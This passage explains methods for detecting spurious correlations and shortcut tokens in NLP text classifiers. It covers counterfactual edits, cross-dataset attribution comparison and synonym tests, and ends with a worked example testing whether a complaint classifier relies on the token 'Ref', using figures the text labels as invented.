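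Chen and Besenk report that their approach found 2.3 times as many verified failures as simpler edits. Most of this gain came from the language model's better rewriting. When the model removed or weakened words, the verified failure rate was 4.63% for words chosen by attribution score and 3.91% for words chosen at random. For insertions, the rates were 2.76% and 2.67%. Averaged over both kinds of edit, using the scores increased the number of failures by only about 12%.

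The checks also let some invalid edits through. In one example, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and the inference model accepts the edit, even though a classifier could reasonably switch to negative. Crowdworkers judged that 5.3% of the edits accepted by the inference model had changed the label. About 81% of the rewrites that removed or weakened a word passed both checks, so perhaps 4% of all such rewrites changed the label and still passed. A flawless classifier would then appear to fail on 4% of the rewrites, close to the measured 4.63%. This estimate is rough, because the 5.3% covers every kind of edit and includes the crowdworkers' mistakes, but it means that individual failures need a human check.

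The individual failures are worth investigating. Removing the word "bug" from a GitHub issue made a classifier fail to recognize it as a bug report, even though the text quoted an error message. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, changed the predicted topic of a headline about European stocks.

### Should the model use the token?

In UNMASK's test on online comments, removing derogatory words like "idiot" lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points, the largest effect in the test. Removing religious keywords lowered it by 43 points. Most people would accept a model relying on derogatory words but worry if it relied on religious ones.

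Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to separate the two kinds automatically. They ran the same classifier on two datasets for the same task, pooled its attention scores for each dataset, rescaled both lists to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. Their reasoning is that a legitimate word should matter in both places, whereas an artifact should matter in only one. For a classifier of film reviews, the comparison might look like this (the scores are invented):

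| Token | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Spielberg | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| ambitious | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The comparison correctly clears "great" and flags "Spielberg". But it wrongly flags "ambitious", a word of praise that rarely describes a restaurant, and it wrongly clears "8" if restaurant reviewers also give marks out of ten.

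The missed "8" illustrates the method's main assumption, that at least one of the datasets lacks the artifact. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this is rarely true when the bias comes from a shared way of collecting data. For example, crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both SNLI and MNLI, so comparing them could make "nobody" look like a legitimate sign of contradiction.

To avoid labeling legitimate words like "ambitious" as artifacts, Wang and colleagues replace each flagged word with near-synonyms. If the classifier's accuracy hardly changes, they treat the word as legitimate. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" switched the prediction from negative to positive, so "bread" looked like an artifact. But the edit produced the odd phrase "loaf I made fresh", which may itself have caused the switch, and the test has no matched control to rule this out. The test could also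 mislabel a legitimate word as an artifact if the model had never learned its rarer synonyms.

Human annotators made the final decision. In SST-2, they confirmed artifacts including "sitcom" and "recycled", though "recycled" is debatable because calling a plot recycled is a criticism.

Haraguchi and colleagues want to avoid such judgements. They call a pattern a shortcut if it works well on data like the training set, but the model also follows it on other data and does badly there. They also reject the idea that words like "good" are safe, because a model that relies on "good" and ignores "not" is still taking a shortcut. When they ran a sentiment classifier trained on tweets on Amazon reviews, it labelled 97.5% of the reviews containing "worst" as negative, and its F1 score on them was 25 points lower than on the whole dataset. They think the cause is neutral reviews that mix praise with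 complaints, where the model responds to only one side.

By this definition "worst" is a shortcut, but it isn't an artifact in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' sense, because it would go with negative labels in ideal data too. The model should keep using "worst" but give more weight to the rest of the review. The definition still requires human judgement, since somebody has to decide that Amazon reviews are a fair test for a classifier of tweets. That means deciding what the model is for, which also determines whether "bug" and "(AFP)" are legitimate. An agency's name may be good evidence if a company only sorts stories from the same news agencies, but it is probably an artifact if the stories come from other sources.

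### A worked test of one token

Suppose a company trains a classifier to separate complaints from other customer emails, and "Ref" ranks third in the pooled list for complaints. The company's complaints form adds a line beginning with "Ref" to every message. "Tel" is a good control because it is about as common as "Ref", appears in the same part of an email and ranks far down the list.

The company takes 400 held-out emails that the classifier labels as complaints and that contain each token exactly once. It edits one token at a time and counts the predictions that flip. It also inserts each token into 400 emails that have neither token and that the classifier doesn't label as complaints. All the numbers are invented:

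| Edit | Flips with "Ref" | Flips with "Tel" |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the token | 48 (12%) | 10 (2.5%) |
| Spell it out ("Reference", "Telephone") | 32 (8%) | 8 (2%) |
| Insert the token at the top | 36 (9%) | 8 (2%) |

Masking "Ref" flips more predictions than masking "Tel", by 9.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 13). Both edits use the same emails, so the company can also compare the results email by email. The prediction flips under both edits for 6 emails, only when "Ref" is masked for 42, and only when "Tel" is masked for 4. If the two edits were equally disruptive, the 46 emails whose predictions flip under only one edit should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 42 to 4 would happen by chance less than once in a million tests. The result would be convincing even if the company had tested 20 tokens from the list.

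The classifier therefore relies on "Ref". Spelling the word out has most of the effect of masking it, so the exact form seems to matter more than the meaning. When the company retrains the classifier four times with new seeds, masking "Ref" flips 9% to 13% of predictions each time, so the reliance is not specific to one training run.

The company looks at a second office, where staff put "Ref" on emails of every kind, to decide whether the reliance is acceptable. The classifier wrongly flags 35 of 140 non-complaint emails with "Ref" and 7 of 140 without it. Masking "Ref" corrects 26 of the 35 errors. For the second office, "Ref" is clearly an artifact. In the first office, it will stay reliable as long as only the complaints form adds it, so the company could reasonably leave the classifier alone there. If it wants one classifier for both offices, it should remove the "Ref" lines from the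 training emails, retrain, and check the second office's errors again.
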